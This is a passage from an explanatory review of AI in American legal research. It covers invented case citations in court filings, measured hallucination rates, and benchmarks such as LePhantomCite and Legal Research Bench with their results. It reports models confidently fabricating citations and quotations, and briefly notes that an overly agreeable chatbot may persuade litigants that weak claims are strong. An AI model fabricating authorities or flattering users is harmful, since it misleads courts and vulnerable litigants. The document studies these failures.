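Zhang and colleagues give the model the later opinion, as do Demir and Canbaz. A lawyer who wants to cite a case from 1998 does not know whether such an opinion exists and has to look through everything that cites the case. Free databases are not yet complete enough for this search. Hellyer's data had 329 usable examples, but Demir and Canbaz could get the later opinion from CourtListener for only 239. A checker that relied on CourtListener alone would have missed the other 90, even if it interpreted every available opinion correctly.

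## 2026: detecting false citations in appellate briefs

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers representing a client in a personal injury claim against an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including quotations. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. As Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'," and according to Hicks, appeals courts now quote that line to other lawyers.

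Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such decisions from courts around the world. With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI tool made up, so it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it had 2,334 by November 23, 2026. About two-thirds of the cases are American, based on October figures from Vaquill, a company that analysed the database. Most involve people without lawyers, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

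The pace seems to have slowed. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, but part of it may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and November 23, 2026, while the four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. Most of the other 254 are probably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the counts for the most recent quarters may grow in the same way.

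Charlotin does not think there are many cases, "all things considered", and 2,334 is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of civil cases pending in American federal courts alone. But courts notice an invented case more easily than a real one cited for a point it does not support, so the database is a better guide to invented cases than to misrepresented ones.

### How often ChatGPT invents a case

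Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who built LePhantomCite, measured how often ChatGPT produces false citations. They took filings in which courts had found false citations and worked out prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt gives the finances of a woman who cannot afford the court's filing fee and asks for an objection to a ruling against her, with relevant cases. The team gave 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025.

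The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the team checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. A citation counted as false if the case did not exist or if its name and its reporter reference belonged to different cases. One document cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that page is the start of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. The increase between those two models would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001). The documents in the experiment averaged about 11 citations. If errors were independent, a document with that many citations would have a 13 percent chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 53 percent chance at GPT-5.1's.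 The newer models also tend to write more citations per document, which raises the risk further.

Newer models cite less famous cases, which may partly explain why they invent more. It cannot be the full explanation, because a GPT-4o model cited the most obscure cases. The median case it cited had 105 citations from other cases, compared with over 500 for GPT-3.5.

These rates do not apply to every user. The prompts come from filings that already contained errors, and the models apparently worked from memory, whereas a ChatGPT user may have web search switched on. The rates also exclude real cases cited for the wrong point, and including them would raise the rates.

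The experiment ends with GPT-5.1, and no one seems to have repeated it with the models of late 2026. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) is a related but much harder test, with about 24,000 questions drawn from 1,000 American opinions. When 20 models had to find or complete a specific citation without search, even the best scored below 7 out of 100. Telling the models they could be uncertain reduced the number of answers they confidently invented, but did not eliminate them. A model drafting a brief can choose cases it remembers well, which is probably why most of its citations are real, but it may fail badly when a lawyer asks for one particular case.

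### Five ways to make a citation false

LePhantomCite tests whether language models can find false citations in someone else's text. Most of the benchmark is 1,000 excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have written them. The researchers inserted errors into half of them.

| Error | Example | How the team made it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | "133 S. Ct. 1017" becomes "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | A program picks a reporter series that does not exist and random volume and page numbers | 158 |
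| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | A program swaps in the name or the reporter reference of another real case | 189 |
| Wrong pincite | "830 F.3d at 514" becomes "830 F.3d at 511" | A program picks a page between the start of the opinion and the right page | 177 |
| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | A language model replaces one or two words with synonyms | 167 |
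| Misstated holding | "These rules cannot support a claim" becomes "Any private policies cannot support a claim", with "under Kansas law" added at the end | A language model rewrites the sentence so that the case no longer supports it | 416 |

The program repeated each invented case or changed name throughout the brief, so that a checker could not spot the error by comparing two mentions of the same case.

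Liu and colleagues based the categories on real court decisions. In one lawsuit, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belonged to a different case. In another, a lawyer credited a Pennsylvania court with a rule about proving defamation that its opinion never mentions. The evidence that wrong page numbers are a problem in AI-written filings is weaker, because the team's example is a lawyer who gave no page numbers at all and got a warning from the judge.

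Some of the inserted errors are less realistic than others. When ChatGPT invents a case, it usually cites a reporter series that exists. A checker can reject the inserted citation "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" just by knowing that the California Reporter has no fourth series. The wrong case names come from a random sample of cases, so many will be unrelated to the subject of the brief. High scores on these two types of error are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

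Misstated holdings have the opposite problem, because some may not be false. The language model had instructions to broaden a sentence that contained a limit and to add a limit to one that did not. Suppose the bakery's lawyer cites a case for the rule that courts read an unclear clause against the company that drafted it. If the model changes "clause" to "clause in a sales contract", the sentence is narrower, but the case still supports it. Other permitted changes, such as reversing who has to prove a point, produce clear errors. An expert who reviewed 40 of the altered holdings agreed with 95 percent of the labels and called the rest borderline, so doubtful ones are probably a minority.

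### Holdings that models got wrong by themselves

The team also wanted misstatements that language models had made without being asked to. It took 300 answers from a 2024 dataset in which older models had to state the main holding of a case from its citation and year. The dataset's creators had labelled an answer false if the model gave an inconsistent answer when asked again. Liu and colleagues instead checked all 300 against Westlaw. In the original labels, 115 were marked correct, but only 42 were.

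The other 258, which make up 62 percent of the misstated holdings in LePhantomCite, are real model errors in an unusual format. Each is the model's answer followed by "See" and a single citation, with no brief around it. Since 86 percent of the entries in this format are false, a program that learned to recognise the format could flag them all and be right most of the time without opening a case. This matters most for anyone who trains a checker on the dataset. Separate scores for the two sources of misstated holdings would show how well a checker does on sentences from real briefs.

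### The checking agent

Liu and colleagues tested five models with and without a set of research tools. With the tools, a model works as an agent. It lists every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt and marks each as correct, false or pending. It then chooses one action at a time:

- look up a citation on CourtListener, or search the site by keyword
- search the web
- download an opinion, search its text or read part of it
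- take notes or think

After each action, the model updates its list. The team calls the method Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design, after a branch of statistics in which a researcher picks the experiment that should reduce uncertainty the most. Here the model is only told to choose its actions that way, and no program calculates the uncertainty. The written list seems to be the useful part, since an earlier agent without one lost track of its decisions when it had many citations to check.

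An agent may take up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 averaged 15.3, although half of the excerpts contain no more than two citations. The excerpts average about 3.5 citations, so GPT-5 took more than four steps per citation. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations would take roughly 440 steps.

The team also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. The agent had web search and a connection to CourtListener but used its own planning method. The comparison with GPT-5 is therefore between two complete systems and does not show which model is better.

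### How a flag counts as correct

A checker returns the passages it identifies as false. A returned passage counts as correct if it contains a passage from the answer key or lies within one. The checker does not have to explain the error, so it gets full credit even if it labels a real case as invented when the error is in the page number.

Long flags score well under the rule. By the published totals, 758 of the 1,300 entries contain an error, so a program that returned every entry whole would have a precision of 58 percent and a recall of at least 68 percent. Its F1 would be about 63, compared with 55 for GPT-5. GPT-5 returned around 650 passages for the 390 test entries, so it did not get its score this way, but anyone using the benchmark to choose between products should limit the length of a flag.

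### What the checkers caught

The table gives the results with tools, in percent. The last five columns are recall for each type of error.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Nonexistent case | Wrong name | Wrong page | Misquotation | Misstated holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 93.5 | 83.8 | 3.6 | 71.7 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 55.0 | 100 | 100 | 52.8 | 95.2 | 83.2 |
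| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1 | 55.1 | 30.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 26.4 | 42.9 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 66.9 | 27.0 | 100 | 100 | 18.9 | 78.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 | 41.1 | 18.6 | 58.1 | 49.1 | 18.9 | 31.0 | 45.8 |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code missed more than a third of the errors, but only a quarter of its flags were false alarms. A lawyer with time to check many flags might prefer GPT-5, while a court clerk with hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code.

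The perfect scores for nonexistent cases come from a small sample, apparently 31 citations, judging by the percentages. A system that caught all 31 could still miss up to about one in ten in the long run.

GPT-5 had a recall of 58.2 percent without tools to look anything up. It must have found those errors from memory or from signs in the text, such as a reporter series that does not exist. Tools raised its recall by 26 points and its precision by four. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, tools raised recall from 43.5 to 66.9 percent, but it also flagged more correct citations as errors. Its precision fell from 25.3 to 16.9 percent, and its F1 fell as well.

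By the same calculation, GPT-5 missed 49 of the 314 errors in the test set, including 25 wrong page numbers and 22 misstated holdings. It ran out of steps before checking 18 of the 49, partly because it often repeated a search that had already failed. It missed 15 others because it stopped early, overlooked part of the text or gave its answer in the wrong format. Giving the model more steps and a more reliable program for running it could fix many of these failures without a better model. Both kinds of failure would be worse in a full brief, which might have 50 times as many citations as a typical excerpt.

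### Missing page numbers

Free copies of opinions often lack the page numbers needed to check a citation. In a May 2026 draft, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reported that GPT-5 caught only 18.2 percent of wrong page numbers. They attributed this to a lack of access to information rather than to the model's ability.

The later results cast some doubt on that explanation. In the newer version of the test, the search tool marks where each printed page begins if CourtListener has that information, and GPT-5 detected 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers. Only about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved lacked page numbers or usable text. If the wrong page numbers were spread evenly over all the opinions, missing data would explain about 20 of the 47 percentage points that GPT-5 missed. The remaining failures must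 have other causes, such as the limit on steps.

Claude Code's 3.6 percent may be due to its instructions. The agent GPT-5 used had detailed advice on page numbers, including an instruction to report accurate quotations cited to the wrong page. Claude Code had the shorter instructions written for models without tools, which probably omitted this advice. If wrong-page errors were excluded, Claude Code's recall would be about 75 percent and GPT-5's about 91 percent.

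Some of the misses may not be mistakes, because judges often make the same point several times in an opinion, and the page the program picked may also support the sentence. The team does not report checking for this.

### Real cases that look invented

The test set includes 132 of the real citations that CourtListener could not match, most of which use Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them, apparently treating a failed look-up as proof that the case was invented. GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code 14.

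GPT-5 often looked for other evidence. When it could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision with only a Westlaw number, it searched the web, found another federal court document that cited the case with the same number, and correctly concluded that the case was real. Claude Code tended to search for the content of the opinion instead. Such a search can confirm that a case exists but not that its Westlaw number is right, so it could miss an error like the one in the *Tinch* citation.

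LePhantomCite cannot reveal this weakness, because the team never altered a citation that was missing from CourtListener. A checker could accept every unfamiliar Westlaw number without lowering its score. In practice, a model can invent a Westlaw number as easily as a page number, and Westlaw citations are the hardest to check without a subscription.

A complete free database would leave most of the false alarms in place. Liu and colleagues write that gaps in free databases account for a substantial share of the weaker models' false alarms, but their totals suggest a smaller role. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised about 1,030 false alarms on the test set, and the 87 missing cases make up 8 percent of that number. The share is about 9 percent for GPT-5 and about 23 percent for Claude Code. The true shares could be somewhat higher, because a checker may flag both a missing case and the quotation attached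 to it.

### Slips in the lawyers' own briefs

Of the 17 real errors GPT-5 found in the original briefs, seven are misspelled names, such as *Fuentes v. Shervin* for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. Three are wrong volume numbers, two are wrong pages and five are misquotations. One lawyer wrote "jurisdiction over all" where the source has "jurisdiction of all".

Two of the 17 errors may be ones that the team's programs inserted but the answer key omits. Both are in a brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, which quotes a Supreme Court decision as saying "so theoretical and broad" instead of "so abstract and sweeping" and cites page 67 of the decision instead of page 68. The programs inserted errors in the same ways, by swapping two words for synonyms and by moving a pincite back towards the start of the opinion. A careless lawyer could also have made both mistakes.

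The 22 passages that the researchers made optional include matters of style, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking", and cases that they could not find but were not confident were invented. Together, these 39 changes to the answer key could have raised GPT-5's precision by at most about six points.

The real slips are mostly harmless, since a judge would still find *Fuentes v. Shevin*. But they show that even careful appellate lawyers make small citation errors, and that a checker can be useful for briefs written without AI tools.

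### When only two citations in a hundred are false

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false, a far higher share than in most briefs, so a checker's precision will be lower in practice. We can use the published totals to estimate roughly how a checker would perform on a brief with 100 citations, two of them false.

The dataset has 3,392 correct citations. The test set contains 30 percent of all entries, so if it contains the same share of the correct citations, it has about 1,018 of them. The number of flags is the number of errors caught divided by the precision.

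| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in the test set, of 314 | 265 | 197 |
| All flags | 650 | 259 |
| False alarms | 385 | 62 |
| False alarms per correct citation | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| **In a brief with 98 correct and 2 false citations** | | |
| Errors caught | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| False alarms | 37 | 6 |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |
| Precision on the benchmark | 41% | 76% |

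The estimate assumes that the two false citations are a typical mix of the benchmark's five errors and that a checker does as well on a whole brief as on a short excerpt. It also counts every false alarm as a separate correct citation. But a checker may flag a correct quotation next to a false case name, or flag the same citation twice, so the number of correct citations flagged would be somewhat lower. The agents would probably be less reliable on a long brief, which would raise that number.

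The rate of two false citations in 100 is also an assumption, but not an extreme one. If the 17 errors the team found were among the roughly 1,000 unaltered citations in the test set, careful lawyers make small errors at about that rate. An unchecked AI draft could have a much higher rate. At seven in 100, close to GPT-5.1's rate in the drafting experiment, precision would be about 14 percent for GPT-5 and 44 percent for Claude Code.

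A tool with a precision of 17 percent can still save time. A lawyer who used Claude Code would read about seven cited passages instead of 100 and would probably find one of the two errors, but the chance of catching both would be only about 39 percent. With GPT-5 that chance would rise to about 71 percent, but the lawyer would have to read 39 passages. A plain look-up on CourtListener would raise about ten false alarms, one for each real case that the site cannot match, and would catch only the invented or misnamed cases.

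Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could screen filings automatically when they arrive or before. At these rates, Claude Code would wrongly flag about six citations in a brief with 100 correct ones, and GPT-5 would flag about 38. A clerk would have to read the cited cases before accusing anyone. If the clerk could not find one of them either, a pro se litigant without a Westlaw subscription might have to prove that a real case exists.

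## 2026: measuring whether legal research is right from start to finish

A legal research memo can cite only real cases and still be wrong because it misses the statute that decides the matter. Testing for this requires questions with known answers. Briefs don't supply them, because each gives only the answer its side wants. For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers write both the questions and the answers. The researchers work at Vals AI, a company that tests AI models and licenses some of its test questions.

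The benchmark has 413 questions on American law. Fifteen lawyers, averaging 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed them, spending about four hours on each question and about 1,650 hours in total. They invented facts so that a model could not recall the answer, and kept a question only if the answer was objective enough for lawyers to agree on. The team has published five questions and holds back the rest to limit contamination.

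### A question about two trailers

One of the published questions resembles the bakery's dispute. A Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company buys them for $85,000 each and leases them to the haulage company for 60 months. After four months the compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt without honouring its warranty. The lease describes the payments as "absolute and unconditional". Can the haulage company stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the trailers?

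The answer depends on Virginia's rules for finance leases. Under these rules, a business generally has to keep paying once it has accepted the goods, and the finance company doesn't guarantee their quality. A good answer must show that this is a finance lease, find the right sections of the Virginia code and apply them.

The lawyers broke each answer down into pass-or-fail criteria, 9.4 on average and 12 for the trailers, and included only points that a correct answer must contain. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and at least one with a weight of 3 covers the central legal conclusion. The main result is an all-pass score, which counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion and passes a source check. An answer fails the source check if any link is invalid or does not lead to the authority named. The team also reports a partial score, the share of the total weight that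 an answer earned.

The criteria can require an answer to cite a particular authority, but neither they nor the source check seems to penalise a false sentence that the answer didn't need. This matters because the models write long answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, compared with 536 for the lawyers' reference answers.

Each model worked as an agent, with up to three hours per question. It could search the web and CourtListener, download pages, and look things up in the documents it had collected. Five of the 13 models passed the trailer question. Among those that failed, Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight real authorities but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited nothing, so a lawyer would have had to redo the research to use its answer. Grok 4.3 never searched CourtListener and earned 76 percent of the weight.

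### Is the judge as good as a lawyer?

GPT-5.4 graded all the answers. To check its grades, three lawyers graded 45 of the answers, on 341 criteria in total. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the lawyers on 87.4 percent of the criteria (kappa 0.715). The corresponding figure for the lawyers was 83.4 percent (kappa 0.644), which might suggest that the model is the better grader.

However, the two figures measure different things. According to the notes on the results, the lawyers' figure is how often pairs of lawyers agreed, not how often each lawyer agreed with the majority. If pairs agreed on 83.4 percent of the criteria, all three lawyers must have agreed on about 75 percent and split two to one on the rest. Each lawyer would then have agreed with the majority about 92 percent of the time, partly because each lawyer's own vote counts towards the majority. GPT-5.4 is probably about as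 good a grader as one more lawyer, and the evidence for this is still much better than the evidence BRIEFME had for its LLM judge.

All-pass scoring could magnify GPT-5.4's mistakes as a judge. It failed about 10 percent of the criteria that the lawyers had passed. If these mistakes fell at random, a perfect answer with nine criteria would pass only about 37 percent of the time. But GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of lawyers on 39 of the 45 whole answers, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few answers. Two lawyers agreed with each other about as often.

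### What the agents got right

The table shows results for eight of the 13 models, all released between February and June 2026. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All-pass | Partial score | All-pass, no tools | Partial score, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9 | 85.4 | 8.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 83.4 | 6.8 | 57.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5 | 85.6 | 7.3 | 58.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2 | 82.7 | 3.4 | 50.3 |
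| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8 | 83.2 | 6.3 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8 | 75.4 | 6.5 | 60.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5 | 75.3 | 2.9 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6 | 68.0 | 2.2 | 42.6 |

The order of the top three could be due to chance. Their lead over the others is more solid.

Without tools, the best model got fewer than one question in ten fully right. It still earned 63 percent of the partial credit, so someone who asks a chatbot a legal question with web search turned off may get an answer that is mostly right but omits something essential.

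All 13 models did far better with tools, but those that made the most tool calls were not the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 calls per question, including eight or nine web searches and about as many searches of case law. Kimi K2.6 made 112, mostly web searches, and did much worse.

Some all-pass failures are more serious than others. Across all 13 models, about 27 percent of the answers passed. Another 30 percent missed at least one of the highest-weight criteria, so they were probably wrong or incomplete on a central point. About 4 percent failed only the source check. The remaining 39 percent or so missed only lower-weight criteria, such as a particular statute or a supporting case. A lawyer could often repair such an answer, but would first have to notice what was missing.

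Drozdov and colleagues do not report how lawyers would score on the same questions, so the best model's score of 42.9 percent does not show that it is worse than a lawyer. An earlier Vals AI study did include lawyers, and the AI products matched or exceeded their accuracy in legal research, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). That study tested ChatGPT and three specialised products on 200 questions. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the leading vendors were absent.

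### Why so many answers are nearly right

If an answer has to meet nine criteria and has an 85 percent chance of meeting each one independently, its chance of meeting all nine is 0.85⁹, or about 23 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of about 85 percent, yet it passed 42.9 percent of the questions, nearly twice the calculated rate.

Part of the difference arises because some questions have only a few criteria and are easier to pass. But the difference also appears on questions with the most criteria. The 13 models had an average partial score of about 79 percent. At that rate, an answer would meet 13 independent criteria less than 5 percent of the time, but the models passed 15.2 percent of questions with 13 or more criteria.

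The errors must therefore cluster, with some answers right throughout and others wrong in several places. This makes sense because an agent that starts from the wrong statute will also miss the exceptions to the right one. Clustered errors are better for a lawyer than the same number spread evenly, since more of the answers are fully usable, though the lawyer still needs a way to identify those answers.

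Models tend to fail on the same questions, so asking a second model is a weaker check than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed on the same questions about 48 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 34 percent expected if their failures were unrelated. A lawyer who ran both models and always picked the better answer would still lack a fully correct one for nearly half of the questions.

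### Harder and easier areas of law

On average, the models passed 44.2 percent of the questions on health law, 32.2 percent on administrative law and 14.9 percent on family law. The team does not explain the low score for family law. The difference matters because people often handle a divorce or custody dispute without a lawyer.

The models also had trouble with questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, for example when courts disagreed or two sets of rules applied at once. They passed 20.4 percent of these questions and 29.9 percent of the others. Every model did worse on them, and the number of criteria doesn't explain the gap.

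Questions about whether a rule was still valid were no harder than average, at 28.7 percent. This result is more encouraging than those of earlier tests in which models often failed to recognise an overruled case. The agents in this test could search for later decisions, and they were asked about a situation rather than asked for a label.

### Newer models

Vals AI now publishes scores for newer models, using only the 208 questions in its private test set. On November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard, passing 116 questions (55.8 percent). Three other models each passed 115, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91 (43.8 percent).

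Newer models do not always score higher on this task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4 percent, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.1 percent. More expensive models do not always score higher either. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 55.3 percent, but the first cost $0.59 per question and the second $23.06. In family law, the best score was 45.5 percent (10 of 22 questions).

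### Short questions and long assignments

*LegalBench*, published in 2023, is one of the best-known tests of legal reasoning. It has about 91,000 items from 36 collections of legal text, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Most are short and test a single step, such as spotting an issue or applying a rule. On October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard with 88.6 percent. GPT-5, from August 2025, had 86.0 percent, so there has been little visible progress in more than a year.

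Readers can infer little about how well a model does research from its LegalBench score. The table compares LegalBench with Legal Research Bench. The Legal Research Bench figures come from the newer leaderboard.

| Model | LegalBench, accuracy | Legal Research Bench, all-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.3 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.4 | 20.7 |
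| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 40.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.8 | 49.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 | 15.9 |

GLM 5.3 scores lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on LegalBench but passes more than twice as many research questions. A law firm that chose between them by LegalBench score would pick the model that does worse on the research questions. The scoring rules explain part of the drop from one column to the other, but not why the order changes.

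Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, made a test of longer assignments. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 grading criteria. An agent gets a folder of documents and a short instruction, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer. In one task, it must review the contracts of a software company that is about to be sold for $458 million and find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. The lawyers' checklist for the agent's report has 57 criteria covering nine issues, and the agent has to meet all of them.

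Three weeks later, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) reported the first results in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*. Scores were very low. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1 percent, and GPT-5.5 had 2.1 percent. Different models led in different areas of law, so they concluded that law firms should use several models together. That advice suits Harvey, which builds such systems, but Harvey has published the main set of tasks, and two outside companies have run the benchmark themselves on 120 unpublished tasks.

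In Vals AI's November 19, 2026 results for *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of the criteria but completed only 27.1 percent of the tasks. Each task has about 60 criteria, so a single weakness in the model's work, or a single mistake by the people who wrote the test, is usually enough to fail it. Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. If each was in a different task, no model could have completed more than 86 percent of the tasks in the earlier version.

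A checklist also measures little of what a report contains beyond the listed items. For the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the testing company Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey to add a check for statements that the source documents contradict or don't support. A report with a serious error of this kind scores zero. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0 percent of the criteria, the most of any model in the top 15, but it averaged 1.68 serious errors per task, and its final score was 8.9 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8 percent of the criteria, averaged 0.06 serious errors and scored 15.0 percent. The leader, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, scored 20.8 percent. Legal Research Bench would be a better test with a similar check.

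### When the person asking is not a lawyer

Harvey's agents have to find the relevant facts in a folder of documents, but in Legal Research Bench a lawyer has already picked them out. In the trailer question, one such fact is that the haulage company received a copy of the finance company's purchase contract before signing the lease, which is one of the conditions that can make the deal a finance lease. A business owner without a lawyer would be more likely to write that the trailers had broken down and ask whether the payments could stop. To answer well, a model would have to ask about the paperwork, and Legal Research Bench does not test whether it would.

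In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks measure the upper bound of a model's performance because experts prepare the questions, while access to justice depends on the lower bound. Pro se litigants leave out important facts, bury others in a long story and start from mistaken ideas about the law. Lou and Shin cite research in which models silently filled in missing details 41 percent of the time instead of asking for them. Hu and colleagues add that members of the public often can't check the answer they receive.

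Lou and Shin also ran an experiment with 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law exams. They put a typing error in every second word or surrounded the question with sentences about scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. But the three models they tested (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) were small and already old. The changes were also unrealistic, since most people type more accurately than that and don't describe scenery when they ask a legal question. The experiment shows how such a test might work, but it is poor evidence about the models people use now.

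They also warn that the gap between lawyers and everyone else may widen as models improve, because training for better reasoning has made some models less likely to flag missing information. But a stronger model might equally be better at finding the relevant facts in a rambling story. No benchmark yet measures this well enough to settle the question.

### AI-written complaints in court

Court records offer some evidence about how people without lawyers use these tools. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 11.3 percent of the cases brought before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9 percent of those brought afterwards. *Pro Se Automation*, a separate study of about 4.6 million cases, found a similar rise, to 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025.

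Cohen-Sasson then examined 12,842 pro se complaints from CourtListener, in civil rights cases and a broad category of disputes under other statutes. A program flagged a complaint as probably AI-written if it had a high combined score for sentences of similar length, words that AI text overuses and a varied vocabulary. The main comparison covers complaints that were filed after ChatGPT's release and did not use a court's standard form.

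| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, of cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints had more citations but did worse in court. The difference in wins is uninformative because only three of the 47 flagged cases were won. The difference in dismissals is unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't mean AI caused it. AI tools may have helped people file weak cases that they would otherwise have dropped. A chatbot that agrees too readily may also persuade someone that a weak claim is strong. The tools may also produce citations when the complaint needs facts. Federal judges dismiss complaints whose facts don't make the claim plausible.

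Timing may also explain some of the difference. The comparison covers only cases that have ended, and the share of flagged complaints rose steadily after 2022. Flagged cases are therefore newer on average, so more of the long ones are still pending, and those counted are disproportionately ones that ended quickly, often in a dismissal. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges the problem of pending cases, but comparing complaints filed in the same month would be more convincing.

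The flag is also uncertain. If the share of flagged complaints among finished cases is typical, roughly a fifth of the flagged complaints have a style that the program would have flagged even before ChatGPT. AI may have helped with other complaints without leaving a trace in their style. Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of people whose first language isn't English. If such plaintiffs also lose more often for other reasons, the comparison would wrongly attribute those losses to AI.

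The study still gives a reason not to judge a complaint by how much it reads like legal writing. It doesn't show whether the citations were real or relevant. The complaints also date from September 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the newest models. Even so, a benchmark could use these real pro se complaints to test whether a model finds the facts that matter and asks for the missing ones. That would address much of Lou and Shin's criticism.

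### Questions without one right answer

The main dispute in the bakery's case is whether the liability clause covers fire damage. That question would probably not qualify for Legal Research Bench, because two competent lawyers could reasonably disagree. The benchmark could include a question about which rule Ohio courts apply to unclear clauses. The bakery's lawyer would still have to decide whether to lead with that rule or with the faulty thermostat, how to deal with a precedent that favours the manufacturer, and whether to accept a settlement.

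Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out strategy, advice to clients, negotiation and drafting choices with no single correct answer. Filings contain some of this, since a brief shows which arguments the lawyer chose, in what order, and how the lawyer handled unfavourable cases. But it doesn't show whether a different choice would have worked better, so it can't serve as an answer key for strategy.

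Parties often appeal because their lawyers disagree, so leaving out disputed questions may also make the models look better than they would in a real appeal. The models did worst when authorities conflicted, and the benchmark includes such conflicts only where lawyers could agree on the answer.
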